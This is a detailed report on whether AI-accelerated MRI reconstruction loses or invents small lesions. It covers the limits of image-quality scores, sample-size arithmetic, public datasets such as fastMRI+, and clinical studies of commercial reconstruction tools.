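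A 320 by 320 image has 98,596 such windows, and a lesion six pixels across touches 144 of them. If a network erased the lesion and SSIM fell from 0.9 to 0 in all 144, the average would fall by only 0.0013. Erasing a faint lesion would lower it even less. Suppose a lesion fills half a window, differs from a flat background by 2 per cent of the maximum brightness, and is erased, so that the reconstruction is flat throughout. The covariance is then zero, but SSIM in that window is still about 0.9 because the constant c₂ is nine times the variance the lesion produces.

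One score can also improve while the other worsens. When Zbontar and colleagues strengthened the smoothing in a total variation reconstruction of fat-suppressed knee scans at 8× acceleration, PSNR rose from 26.4 to 26.5 dB, but SSIM fell from 0.417 to 0.357.

### What an erased stroke does to PSNR

Mai and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of a lost lesion on PSNR. Let f be the lesion's share of the total volume, and r the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by the mean squared error outside it. The error of the whole scan is then

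MSE = f · MSE_lesion + (1 − f) · MSE_rest = MSE_rest · (1 + f(r − 1))

If the network reconstructed the lesion as accurately as everything else, r would be 1 and the bracket would equal 1. Compared with that case, PSNR changes by

|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

A small stroke of 100 mm³ is about 6 mm across. In a brain of 1.4 litres, its share f is 100/1,400,000, or 0.00007. With r = 100, the term in brackets is 1.007 and PSNR falls by 0.03 dB. The table gives the result for this stroke and two other lesions, with the same brain volume and r.

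| Erased lesion | Volume | Fall in PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Microhaemorrhage (a tiny bleed) | 5 mm³ | 0.0015 dB |
| Small deep stroke | 100 mm³ | 0.03 dB |
| Stroke in the brain's outer layer | 500 mm³ | 0.15 dB |

An r of 100 means that the typical error inside the lesion is ten times the typical error elsewhere. This would happen if a network erased a lesion with a contrast of 20 per cent of the maximum brightness from an image that otherwise had a PSNR of 34 dB. If the rest of the image were twice as accurate, r would be 400 and erasing the lesion would lower the PSNR by 0.12 dB. A lost lesion therefore affects the score more when the rest of the reconstruction is more accurate.

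Papers usually report PSNR as an average over many patients, to two decimal places. If one test patient in a hundred had the small stroke and the network erased it, the average would fall by 0.0003 dB.

These figures show that a high PSNR is not evidence that small lesions survived. They are calculations that assume the error outside the lesion is uniform. Mai and colleagues did not measure them in any reconstruction, and the figures don't indicate how often a network erases a stroke.

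One remedy is to compute the scores only where the lesion is. *Vision-Language Model-Guided Deep Unrolling Enables Personalized, Fast MRI* (2026) introduces versions of PSNR and SSIM restricted to the lesion areas that experts marked in fastMRI+. *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI* (2026) uses 13,653 such areas from 815 knee scans. Nikhil Deveshwar of the University of California, San Francisco, came to favour such scores after noticing invented fine structures that did not show up in whole-image scores, according to UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging's *Deep Generative and Hardward Accelerated MRI With Nikhil Deveshwar, PhD* (2026). Local scores prevent the rest of the image from diluting errors in the lesion, but someone has to mark the lesion first, and common findings still dominate an average over thousands of marked areas.

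### Better images without better detection

*Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues, 2024) measured image-quality scores and lesion detection on the same scans. The Dutch team collected scans of 1,535 men with suspected prostate cancer from three hospitals. Radiologists had outlined likely significant cancers in 733 of them. The team simulated 4× and 8× accelerated scans, trained a U-Net to reconstruct them, and trained a separate network on full scans to find the cancers. They tested both networks on 306 patients whose scans had not been used to train either.

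The detection score in the table is the area under a curve that plots the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient, from 0.1 to 2.5. A perfect detector would score 2.4.

| Scan | Reconstruction | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | standard | reference | 1.58 |
| 4× | zero-filled | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| 4× | U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| 8× | zero-filled | 0.51 | 0.95 |
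| 8× | U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 |

At 4× acceleration, the U-Net closed almost a third of the gap in SSIM between the zero-filled image and a perfect match, but only about a seventh of the gap in detection, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Its SSIM of 0.78 was also far below 1, so the study does not show that detection would suffer at the higher scores of better networks.

When the team counted patients instead of lesions, sensitivity was 84 per cent for both full scans and 4× scans reconstructed with the U-Net. Specificity, the share of patients without likely cancer whom the detector correctly cleared, fell from 75 to 54 per cent. At that threshold, acceleration led to more false alarms but did not increase the number of missed patients. The published examples include one lesion that the detector found only in the reconstruction and another that it found only in the full scan.

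The detector is also an imperfect stand-in for a radiologist. Van Lohuizen and colleagues chose not to retrain it on reconstructed images, so part of the decline may reflect an unfamiliar image texture that a person would quickly get used to. In a check on 30 cases, one radiologist assessed whether the full and accelerated images were consistent. These assessments agreed only weakly with the detector's results at 4× (a kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately at 8× (0.4). The team also worked from finished images without separate coil data, and used only one of the several image types that radiologists use for the prostate.

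The study does show that SSIM can improve without a matching improvement in detection. Noordman, Yakar and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* that evaluators may mistake perceived image quality for diagnostic value. Software detectors are attractive because they are fast. The one in the study assessed 918 scans in under half an hour, a job that the Dutch team estimated would take a radiologist at least two to three weeks. But training a detector takes many examples of the disease, and there are too few examples of a rare abnormality.

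### How many cases are enough?

Radiologists can look for lost lesions directly, but they need enough patients who have them. Suppose that a study includes n patients with a certain lesion and the lesion survives in all of them. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

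The rule of three approximates the highest plausible miss rate when a study finds no misses, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact form. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not occur in any trial participant. With 30 patients and no misses, the miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 300 patients if there are no misses, 473 if there is one, and 628 if there are two.

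A hospital would have to perform about 1.5 million scans to encounter 300 cases of a lesion that occurs in 1 of 5,000 scans. That is more than 36 times the number of extra scans Alberta expects from its AI software each year.

Researchers can avoid most of that work by collecting known cases from many hospitals. But a case is known because somebody found the lesion, usually on a standard scan, so these collections contain too few of the faint lesions that are most at risk. Hospital archives also tend to keep the finished images but not the raw data needed to simulate a faster scan.

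The rule of three also underestimates how many patients a study needs, because it assumes that the network causes every miss. Radiologists overlook lesions on full scans too, and the same radiologist may report a lesion on one reading but not on the next. Suppose that, purely because of this variation, 2 per cent of lesions are reported only on the full scan and another 2 per cent only on the fast one. By the standard formula for paired comparisons, a study would then need about 2,500 patients with the lesion to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the fast scan misses no more than one additional lesion in a hundred.

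There are many rare diseases, and each needs its own evidence. If a study includes 300 lesions, ten each of 30 kinds, and all survive, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 per cent for the whole group but 26 per cent for any one kind. Pooling can also hide the complete loss of a rare lesion. If a network preserves 997 common lesions but erases all three examples of a rare one, the pooled miss rate is 0.3 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.8 per cent. Results can differ between common findings too. *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* reported perfect detection of bone marrow swelling at both 2× and 4×, while sensitivity for partial tendon tears was 99.5 per cent at 2× and 96.8 per cent at 4×.

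Pooling lesions is reasonable if they affect the measurements in similar ways. A network that preserves hundreds of small bright spots with various causes will probably preserve another small bright spot. But there is no agreed method for deciding which known lesions a rare one resembles.

### What fastMRI+ contains

The main public source of disease labels for raw MRI data is fastMRI+ (Zhao, Yaman and colleagues, 2021), for which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities in fastMRI images. It has 16,154 boxes in 22 categories on 1,172 knee scans, and 7,570 boxes in 30 categories on 1,001 of the 5,847 brain scans. One radiologist labelled all the knees and another all the brains, so the team could not measure how often a second expert would have agreed. Each radiologist saw only one series of images per patient, although a diagnosis normally requires several, and the team warns that the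 labels may be incomplete.

There are far fewer independent cases than boxes, because the radiologists drew a new box on every slice in which an abnormality appeared. The 5,658 boxes for meniscal tears come from 663 patients. For some of the labels, the right-hand column of the table uses the exact form of the rule of three to give the highest miss rate that would remain possible if the abnormality survived in every labelled patient.

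| Label | Patients | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Meniscal tear | 663 | 0.5% |
| Brain mass | 46 | 6% |
| Lacunar infarct (small deep stroke) | 32 | 9% |
| Mass outside the brain tissue | 11 | 24% |
| Severe sprain of the posterior cruciate ligament | 3 | 63% |
| Pineal cyst | 1 | 95% |

Only two abnormalities, meniscal tears and partial loss of cartilage, have at least 300 patients. Even fewer patients are available for testing. The 1,172 labelled knee scans are equal in number to the fastMRI training set (973) and validation set (199) combined, so training a network on the usual set leaves about 199 labelled knees that it has not seen.

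The 30 brain categories do not include haemorrhage, and the label for small deep strokes does not distinguish a new stroke, which needs urgent treatment, from an old scar. Adding labels would not solve this, because the labelled series lack diffusion images, which show how freely water moves in tissue and are the usual way to recognise a new stroke. They also lack the type of image radiologists use to look for tiny bleeds. Other public collections contain labelled strokes, but Mai and colleagues point out that these collections contain only processed images, not raw data.

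A hospital can collect its own data, as Arefeen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did for *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They collected raw data, including diffusion images, from stroke patients in Texas and compared standard scans accelerated about 2× with simulated scans accelerated about 4× in 80 people. Two neuroradiologists rated the image quality and the clarity of the grey matter, white matter and ventricles. They did not record whether each stroke was still visible, so the study did not test lesion preservation, although its patients were suitable for such a test. One reader scored the 4× images slightly higher on most measures, while the other, who assessed 21 of the patients, tended to prefer the standard ones. Arefeen and colleagues plan to study the effect on diagnosis next.

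### Why simulated fast scans flatter a method

Most databases offer finished images, so researchers often convert these back into artificial k-space and delete lines from it. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2021) showed in *Subtle Data Crimes* how this makes a method look better than it is. Many scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured k-space with zeros before transforming it. When a researcher converts the saved image back, the real measurements occupy only the central part of the new k-space. Sampling patterns that favour the centre therefore capture far more of the real data than the stated acceleration implies.

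In one example, the nominal acceleration was 6×, with 17 per cent of the points sampled. After a twofold enlargement, which scanners often apply by default, a sampling pattern that moderately favoured the centre captured 24 per cent of the real data, so the true acceleration was 4.1×. A pattern that strongly favoured the centre captured 38 per cent, so the true acceleration was 2.6×. In tests at a nominal 4×, the enlargement alone reduced the measured error by 26 to 42 per cent. It also made the images sharper and an abnormality in a knee easier to see. The enlargement exaggerates the performance of compressed sensing and neural reconstruction by similar amounts.

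Image compression causes a related bias. When the team saved the images as JPEG files at the default quality, the network's error fell by 30 per cent, although the reconstructions looked no different. The reference scan had gone through the same compression, so it no longer contained the detail that was hardest to reconstruct. A small, faint lesion could lose contrast in the same way before the test begins. *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025) analyses the bias that arises from using databases in which parallel imaging has already filled in missing k-space.

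Using genuine raw data, as in fastMRI, avoids these problems, but a simulated scan still differs from a real one. In *Parallel qMRI Reconstruction from 4x Accelerated Acquisitions* (2025), a network trained on simulated 4× scans scored 1.8 dB lower in PSNR on real 4× scans than on simulated ones, which corresponds to about 50 per cent more squared error. The test covered only one person, and part of the drop may have come from slight movement between the fast scan and the separate reference scan. Tests on real fast scans generally have this difficulty, because their reference comes from a separate scan and matches less exactly than in a simulation.

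### No reference scan in routine use

In routine use, the patient gets only the fast scan. If the network has erased a lesion, the radiologist reports a normal scan. A later scan may show the lesion, but the doctors will probably conclude that it has grown since, or that the radiologist overlooked it.

Counting such cases would not reveal much either. Suppose a hospital group performs 100,000 fast scans, 1 in 5,000 patients has a certain lesion, and the network erases a tenth of these lesions. Twenty patients would have the lesion, and two of them would receive a false normal result. Those two late diagnoses would not stand out from ordinary oversights.

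Outside investigators usually cannot reconstruct a scan with another method, because the raw data rarely leave the scanner. Mai and colleagues consider independent checks of installed products "structurally impossible" without access to those data.

In many studies, radiologists also have help that they would not have in practice. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), two radiologists rated each reconstruction next to a labelled full scan of the same person. Comparing images side by side is a good way to find differences, including missing details, but it does not measure how often a radiologist would reach the right diagnosis from the fast scan alone.

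### What an interchangeability study can show

Interchangeability studies come closer to practice. Each patient has both a standard and a fast scan, and several radiologists read the two separately, without knowing which is which. The researchers then compare two rates of disagreement:

increase in disagreement = D(standard, fast) − D(standard, standard)

D(standard, standard) is how often two radiologists disagree when both read the standard scan. D(standard, fast) is how often they disagree when one of them reads the fast scan instead. If the increase is reliably below a limit chosen in advance, say 5 percentage points, the researchers call the scans interchangeable. This means that using the fast scan adds little to the disagreement that already exists between radiologists.

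The design does not require surgery or a biopsy, which many patients never have, to confirm diagnoses. It measures diagnoses instead of image quality, and it accounts for the fact that radiologists also disagree about standard scans. A good result is strong evidence that the fast scan is adequate for findings that were common among the study's patients.

Measuring overall disagreement between radiologists' readings of fast and standard scans provides little evidence about rare abnormalities. If 1 per cent of patients have a lesion that every radiologist reports on the standard scan, and the fast scan always erases it, disagreement rises by 1 percentage point and the fast scan still passes. If a lesion occurs in 1 of 5,000 patients, a study of 100 patients has a 98 per cent chance of including no cases.

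Comparing how often radiologists disagree can fail to show that a fast scan has erased a faint lesion. Suppose that each radiologist independently reports the lesion on the standard scan with probability p. Two radiologists reading that scan will disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). If the fast scan erases the lesion, its reader never reports it, so that reader and a reader of the standard scan disagree with probability p. When p is below 1/2, this is lower than 2p(1 − p), so erasing the lesion reduces disagreement.

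| Chance of reporting the lesion on the standard scan | Disagreement, both standard | Disagreement, lesion erased from fast scan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 70% | 42% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 30% |

If a fast scan erases a lesion that radiologists report half the time, they disagree with each other as often as before, and if the lesion is fainter, they disagree less, which counts in the fast scan's favour. To detect such losses, researchers need independent evidence that the lesion is there, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

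Small numbers also limit simple agreement studies. Mai and colleagues describe a comparison of a two-minute brain protocol with a ten-minute one, in which two neuroradiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 examinations. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The spot was smaller than the slice thickness, and the fast scan used thicker slices, so the reconstruction may not have been the cause. One such case in 66 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

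### How researchers test their methods in practice

To find out how common suitable tests are, Mai and colleagues searched seven databases in July 2026 for studies of accelerated or AI-based brain MRI. Three reviewers divided 26,924 records among themselves, obtained 1,068 papers in full and included 263. They recorded how each study had tested its method. If a study used human readers, they also assessed it for bias using QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for research on diagnostic tests.

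Only 57 of the 263 studies had human readers, and only 18 combined a reader assessment with a score such as PSNR on the same data. None calculated how well the scores' ranking of images matched radiologists' diagnostic judgements. The share of studies with readers was 32 per cent up to 2019, fell to 18 per cent in 2020–2022, and has since risen slightly to 21 per cent. Among the four largest groups, studies of generative methods were the most likely to mention hallucination or instability, at 39 per cent, but only 11 per cent of those studies had readers. In 23 of the 57 studies with readers, the way researchers chose patients carried a high risk of bias.

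These counts are lower bounds because the reviewers took most categories from titles, abstracts and keywords, and so missed tests described only in the main text. They recorded a pixel-based score in only 84 of the 263 studies, which they call implausible as a description of what researchers do. The true number of studies that pair scores with readers is therefore probably higher than 18. The reviewers also did not check how consistently different reviewers would have assigned these categories.

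The search terms also did not cover model observers, which are programs that estimate how detectable a given lesion is. The review found no study that used one, but it could have missed studies that describe their tests only as model observer studies. Because the review counts tests rather than failures, it does not estimate how often networks lose lesions.

From the gaps they found, Mai and colleagues derive five requirements for tests of safety:

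| Requirement | Situation in the 263 studies |
|---|---|
| Measure the lesion itself, or performance on a diagnostic task, alongside any whole-image score | 60 of the 84 studies with a pixel-based score recorded no other kind of measure |
| Compare scores with radiologists' readings of the same data | 18 studies did |
| Use methods that still work without a perfect reference scan | 69 studies relied entirely on a full scan, which is unreliable if the patient moved |
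| Report performance under changed scanning conditions as a main result | 76 studies mentioned the issue, mostly as a caveat |
| Check the image specifically for hallucinations | agreement with the measurements is a common check, but cannot reveal changes in the null space |

They add that the test data must contain the diseases in question. Without any new data, authors could report, next to their PSNR, how much it would change if the smallest lesion they claim to preserve disappeared. The other requirements mostly depend on a public collection of raw data from patients with new strokes and bleeds, confirmed by something other than the images under test. Engineering groups tend to have raw data but not from such patients, while clinical groups have the patients and the radiologists but seldom the raw data. Only 13 of the 263 studies both released their code and had readers assess the images.

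## What have studies of scanned patients found?

When radiologists compare an AI-accelerated scan with a standard scan of the same patient, they usually find the same abnormalities. The evidence is strongest at 2× acceleration and for common findings. At 4×, they miss a few subtle tears that the standard scan shows. In some individual patients, small lesions faded or vanished on a commercial fast scan, although the fast scan often differed from the standard one in other ways besides reconstruction. Most of these studies include few small lesions and hardly any rare ones.

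### Knees, spines and shoulders

The best-designed studies supporting fast scans are interchangeability studies, which test whether using a fast scan increases disagreement between radiologists. Recht and colleagues (2020) and Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this for the knee, and Almansour, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) for the spine. All three groups concluded in favour of the fast scans. The two 2023 studies used real fast scans rather than simulated ones. These results are good evidence that fast scans are reliable for common findings such as torn menisci, but not for rare lesions.

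*Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* counted the lesions that each reader missed. The 88 patients, who all had shoulder pain, each had a standard scan, a 2× scan and a 4× scan on the same day, all on one model of scanner. A typical series took about four minutes at standard speed and about one minute at 4×. Slice thickness and the other basic settings stayed the same, so the scans differed only in how much data they collected and how the software reconstructed it. Four radiologists with 4 to 25 years of experience read the fast scans blind and in random order. Their readings were compared with the standard scan, which two of the four had interpreted together beforehand.

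The last two columns of the table add up the results of all four readers, so 24 patients with bone marrow swelling make 96 readings.

| Finding | Seen on the standard scan | Missed at 2× | Missed at 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow swelling | 24 patients | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Torn tendon | 60 tendons | 0 of 240 | 8 of 240 |
| Torn labrum (the rim of cartilage around the socket) | 9 patients | 0 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

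The paper's tables are slightly inconsistent about the tendons. One lists 58 torn tendons instead of 60 and includes a miss at 2×. By either count, the readers missed more torn tendons at 4× than at 2×.

The pattern fits the theory that faint structures are lost first. Bone marrow swelling, which nobody missed at either speed, is usually a broad area of altered signal, while a partial tendon tear can be a thin bright line. In a 52-year-old patient, the standard scan clearly showed a small partial tear near where the tendon joins the bone. At 2× the tear was slightly fainter, and at 4× a radiologist could have missed it. The readers' median confidence about partial tears, on a scale from 1 to 4, also fell from 3.8 on the standard scans to 3.6 at 2× and 3.3 at 4×. According to the paper, Xie and colleagues (2024) had likewise found slightly fewer partial tears of one shoulder tendon on accelerated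 scans.

The paper's sensitivities for partial tears, 99.5 per cent at 2× and 96.8 per cent at 4×, deserve caution. The 29 partial tears gave 116 readings, so a single miss would lower the sensitivity from 100 to 99.1 per cent, and 99.5 per cent is not a possible result. The same two percentages appear elsewhere in the paper as the overall accuracy of the two less experienced readers for all findings. They probably belong there, in which case the study has no separate figure for partial tears.

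Even the clean results at 2× do not rule out a substantial miss rate. By the exact form of the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent for bone marrow swelling, with no misses among 24 patients, and 28 per cent for a torn labrum, with none among nine. Having four readers does not help much, because none of them can see a lesion that the software has erased. The two readers who had set the reference may also have remembered some of the cases, which would make the fast scans look better than they are. Since no surgeon checked the findings, the study could not count tears that the standard scan had failed to show.

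### Half the scan time in routine use

In most studies of commercial products, radiologists rate how good the images look, and the ratings are generally favourable. Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, tested Deep Resolve, a Siemens product, on 26 patients at a hospital in Philadelphia. The patients had 113 series of images, each in both a conventional and an accelerated version, covering the brain, spine, neck and several smaller regions. Acceleration cut the average time per series from 111 seconds to 54. The saving came partly from measuring fewer lines and partly from taking fewer *averages*, the repeat measurements that a scanner combines to reduce noise.

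Four readers compared each pair side by side without knowing which version was which. They rated their preference from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the accelerated version. The average was 3.56 overall, 3.33 for diagnostic quality and 3.07 for artefacts, so the readers slightly preferred the accelerated images and saw no real difference in artefacts. Some of their written comments were less favourable, such as that the accelerated version showed less contrast between grey and white matter on one type of brain image.

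The readers agreed poorly with one another. Lyo and colleagues took this as a sign that the two versions were equivalent in practice, and one reader described some comparisons as splitting hairs. But poor agreement can also mean that the readers cared about different things. The rating form did not ask them to list abnormalities, so the study has no count of lesions lost or preserved. The hospital chose patients based on when the scanner had time for both versions, not on their disease.

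In *Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences*, Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 patients with knee pain who had a conventional scan of 13 minutes 27 seconds and then a fast one of 6 minutes 45 seconds. They used SubtleMR, a post-processing tool from Subtle Medical, to clean up the fast images. Two radiologists found no significant difference in diagnostic value between the two scans, but one gave the fast images lower marks for bone marrow in three of the four series, and both saw more artefacts in one series.

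That result is weaker than it sounds. The diagnostic score, which ran from "non-diagnostic" to "diagnostic", recorded only whether an image was good enough for a diagnosis, so a reader could give both scans full marks even if one lacked a small lesion. The team had no independent reference, such as surgical findings, and did not include patients scanned for tumours. With 43 patients, a real difference could also have failed to reach statistical significance. One of the team worked for Subtle Medical. However, the fast scan always came last, when patients were more likely to move, which put the software at a disadvantage.

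Some studies could not have detected the loss of a lesion in their own scans. Mandel, Hiremath and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans*, tested a product called DeepFoqus-Accelerate at up to 4× acceleration. They scanned 18 healthy volunteers and took their examples of disease from fastMRI, so the study relied on simulated fast scans for disease.

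### Brain metastases

A better network can help radiologists find small tumours. Brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body, are a demanding test because many are only a few millimetres wide and one patient can have a dozen or more. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) studied 47 patients at a hospital in Tokyo. Of these, 21 had a total of 117 metastases, 68 of which measured less than 5 mm.

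Each patient had one scan, which took two and a half minutes with parallel imaging at about 2.5×. The team reconstructed it twice with software from Canon, the scanner's manufacturer, once using an older network that removed noise and once using a newer one that also increased the resolution. Three readers looked for metastases in both versions, in sessions at least a week apart. Two other doctors had compiled the reference list of metastases using earlier and later scans, other types of image and the patients' records. This reference is unusually strong because it could include a metastasis that neither version of the scan showed clearly.

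| Reader | Found with the older network (of 117) | Found with the newer network (of 117) | Under 5 mm, older network (of 68) | Under 5 mm, newer network (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 92 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 102 | 107 | 58 | 62 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 36 | 41 |

The main score rises when readers mark real metastases with more confidence than they mark normal tissue. The score was 0.842 with the newer network and 0.797 with the older one, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). The number of metastases found did not change significantly for any reader, and the first reader found three fewer with the newer network. False alarms fell for all three readers, from 0.47 to 0.23 per patient for the third. So the improvement seems to have come at least as much from fewer false alarms as from finding more metastases.

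Both versions used a neural network, so the study cannot show whether AI reconstruction loses metastases that a conventional scan would reveal. It does show how much readers contribute to missed metastases, since they missed between 10 and 41 of the 117, depending on the reader and the network. Among that many misses, two or three more caused by a network would be hard to notice unless somebody checked each missed lesion individually.

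Studies of other parts of the body also found clearer images. *Deep learning-enhanced super-resolution diffusion-weighted liver MRI* reported that readers gave liver lesions an average visibility score of 4.13 with AI reconstruction and 3.73 without it. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* found that AI sharpened edges in scans of the eye sockets, but the two readers were no more confident about detecting abnormalities. One reader generally preferred the AI images for detail inside the tissue, while the other rated them lower for it in three of the four comparisons. Sharper edges evidently don't guarantee better detail inside the tissue, which readers need to see a small lesion surrounded by normal tissue.

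### Lesions that faded or vanished

In the most worrying published case, a patient's standard contrast-enhanced brain scan showed several probable micrometastases (very small tumour deposits). They seemed to have disappeared on a follow-up scan that used a commercial AI acceleration tool, but a later standard scan showed them again. The radiologists had ruled out a slight change in the position or angle of the slices as the cause.

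The third scan makes the case persuasive. It showed the deposits in the same places as the first scan, so it is much more likely that the fast scan missed them than that the tumours had responded to treatment. From the first two scans alone, a doctor could reasonably have concluded that the treatment had worked. The case does not establish why the fast scan missed the deposits, because the images were published without the acceleration factor or the fast scan before software processing. A single patient also cannot show how often this happens.

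Another patient had several small bright spots in the white matter of the brain. The standard series took 3 minutes 38 seconds. A commercial tool shortened it to 45 seconds, an acceleration of nearly 5×, which is higher than usual for such tools. Several of the spots, though still visible, became so faint that a radiologist might have overlooked them. The contrast of the whole image also changed.

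The opposite error occurred in a scan of the lower spine. The accelerated image showed an uneven signal inside the spinal canal that could have been mistaken for a tumour, but a standard scan several days later was normal. The network may not have caused this, because the fluid around the spinal cord moves and its brightness depends on the timing of the radio pulses, which can change when a hospital shortens a series.

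One comparison of AI-accelerated and standard scans included 94 metastases in 33 patients. Readers missed five of them on the accelerated images, and were most likely to miss metastases that were smaller than 4 mm and took up little contrast agent. Descriptions of this comparison also give a sensitivity of 92 per cent, but finding 89 of 94 is a sensitivity of 95 per cent. The two figures may count different things. The lower one could, for example, include metastases that readers also missed on the standard images.

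Five misses in 94 are consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 2 to 12 per cent, and the range would be wider if it accounted for several metastases often coming from one patient. Missing another very small metastasis may change little for someone with ten known ones, but a patient whose only metastasis is missed may be told that the cancer has not reached the brain. The comparison did not find a difference in the volumes that radiotherapy specialists outlined for treatment on the two kinds of image.

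### New artefacts in good-looking images

*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published figure for new artefacts. Deep Resolve Boost is the part of the Siemens software that removes noise. In the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote, image quality with accelerated scanning was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, and the same as or better than that of the standard series in 95.7 per cent. Yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated series contained artefacts that the standard series did not have, and in 27.3 per cent existing artefacts were more pronounced.

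If both percentages refer to the same set of series, at least 80 per cent of the series (95.7 + 84.8 − 100) had both equal or better quality and a new artefact. The overall quality ratings therefore did not reveal the new artefacts. The readers in Philadelphia, who tested software from the same family, may have seen no difference in artefacts because they judged which version had fewer overall, and an image can lose some old artefacts while it gains new ones. Another possible reason is that they looked at more spines than brains.

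Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations "are not rare events", but the figure of 84.8 per cent does not show that. Artefacts also include streaks and ghosts that a radiologist would recognise at once, and the quoted results do not separate these from hallucinations. Many of the new artefacts were in the brainstem and deep grey matter, far from the receiver coils, where parallel imaging amplifies noise most. Some of them may therefore come from the faster scan rather than the network.

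In two patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better than the standard ones, but showed new areas resembling disease in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Other series from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional images, confirmed that there were no lesions there, which allowed the radiologists to dismiss these areas as artifacts.

The accelerated images showed the anatomy less well in the brainstem, the cerebellum and the hippocampus, a small structure important for memory. This result matters more for missed abnormalities, because a small lesion in one of these places would presumably be harder to see too. The quoted results do not include a count of missed lesions, so this is an inference.

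### What studies of commercial tools have measured

Seven radiologists tried to collect all the published evidence on approved products by asking the makers for it. By the time they published their findings in November 2025, they had 93 studies with about 12,000 patients. Nearly all the studies rated image quality by eye (94 per cent) or measured signal against noise or contrast over large areas (90 per cent). Far fewer examined small lesions separately:

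| Separate analysis of small lesions | Tools from scanner makers (82 studies) | Independent tools (11 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22% | 82% |
| Unclear | 44% | 9% |
| No | 34% | 9% |

The right-hand column's much higher share represents only nine of eleven studies. It shows that the few studies of independent tools addressed the more relevant question more often, not that those tools are safer. All eleven were about the brain or nervous system, where small lesions are a routine concern. The studies of scanner makers' tools covered many parts of the body, and some assessed diagnostic accuracy in general, which reflects small lesions indirectly. One of the better studies in this group looked specifically at small liver lesions in 152 patients, comparing a fast scan that took a single held breath with a standard one that took several.

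The collection also had no studies of the image types that radiologists use to look for tiny bleeds (microbleeds), or of those that show blood vessels or blood flow. Asari and colleagues cite separate work in which super-resolution software showed microbleeds well, so this gap may be closing.

The seven radiologists concluded that hallucinations remain poorly studied but are probably rare at the acceleration recommended for clinical use. They reasoned that most hospitals use 2× to 4× acceleration, where such errors are uncommon, and noted that nobody had reported hallucinations from commercial tools used as recommended. Two of them had ties to relevant companies. One was the founder and chief executive of AI Medical, and the other held stock or stock options in Subtle Medical.

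Their own examples do not fit this conclusion well. The vanished micrometastases, the faded white-matter spots and the false spinal tumour all come from the same publication, and all three involved commercial tools. The white-matter case can be discounted because the scan was accelerated too much, at nearly 5×, and the scan settings probably explain the false tumour. On the published evidence, neither explanation applies to the micrometastases, though the hospital may have used settings that the maker would not recommend.

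"Probably rare" is still a reasonable guess for lesions in general, and it agrees with the shoulder study, in which readers missed almost nothing at 2×. But a lack of reports is weak evidence for it, since the loss of the micrometastases was discovered only because the patient went back to a standard scan. The conclusion also covers hallucinations as a whole rather than any one kind of lesion.

### The network or the scan settings?

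Hospitals often change several settings at once to speed up a scan, and each change can hide a lesion even without AI reconstruction. Slice thickness is the simplest example. Each pixel shows the average signal through the full depth of the slice, so a lesion 2 mm thick keeps at most 67 per cent of its contrast in a 3 mm slice and at most 40 per cent in a 5 mm slice. Larger pixels reduce a small lesion's contrast in the same way, by averaging its signal with that of the tissue beside it.

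Husain and colleagues saved time mainly by using fewer averages, which makes the image noisier. Going from two averages to one raises the noise by 41 per cent, and going from three to one raises it by 73 per cent. Only one series was cut from three averages to one, and it was also the one in which both readers saw more artefacts. However, it was also the last series of the examination, when patients were most restless. Shorter intervals between pulses change the brightness of different tissues, so a lesion may blend into its surroundings.

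The table lists what else differed in the cases where a lesion was missed or became fainter. It includes the tiny spot that was less visible in one of the 66 paired brain examinations described by Mai and colleagues.

| Lesion | What else changed | Role of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Partial shoulder tear, faint at 4× | nothing apart from the amount of data | the network failed to make up for the missing data |
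| 5 of 94 brain metastases | lower resolution | uncertain, since larger pixels weaken small lesions |
| White-matter spots at nearly 5× | contrast of the whole image | uncertain |
| Possible recent stroke, 1 of 66 examinations | thicker slices | possibly none |
| Probable micrometastases | not published | unknown |

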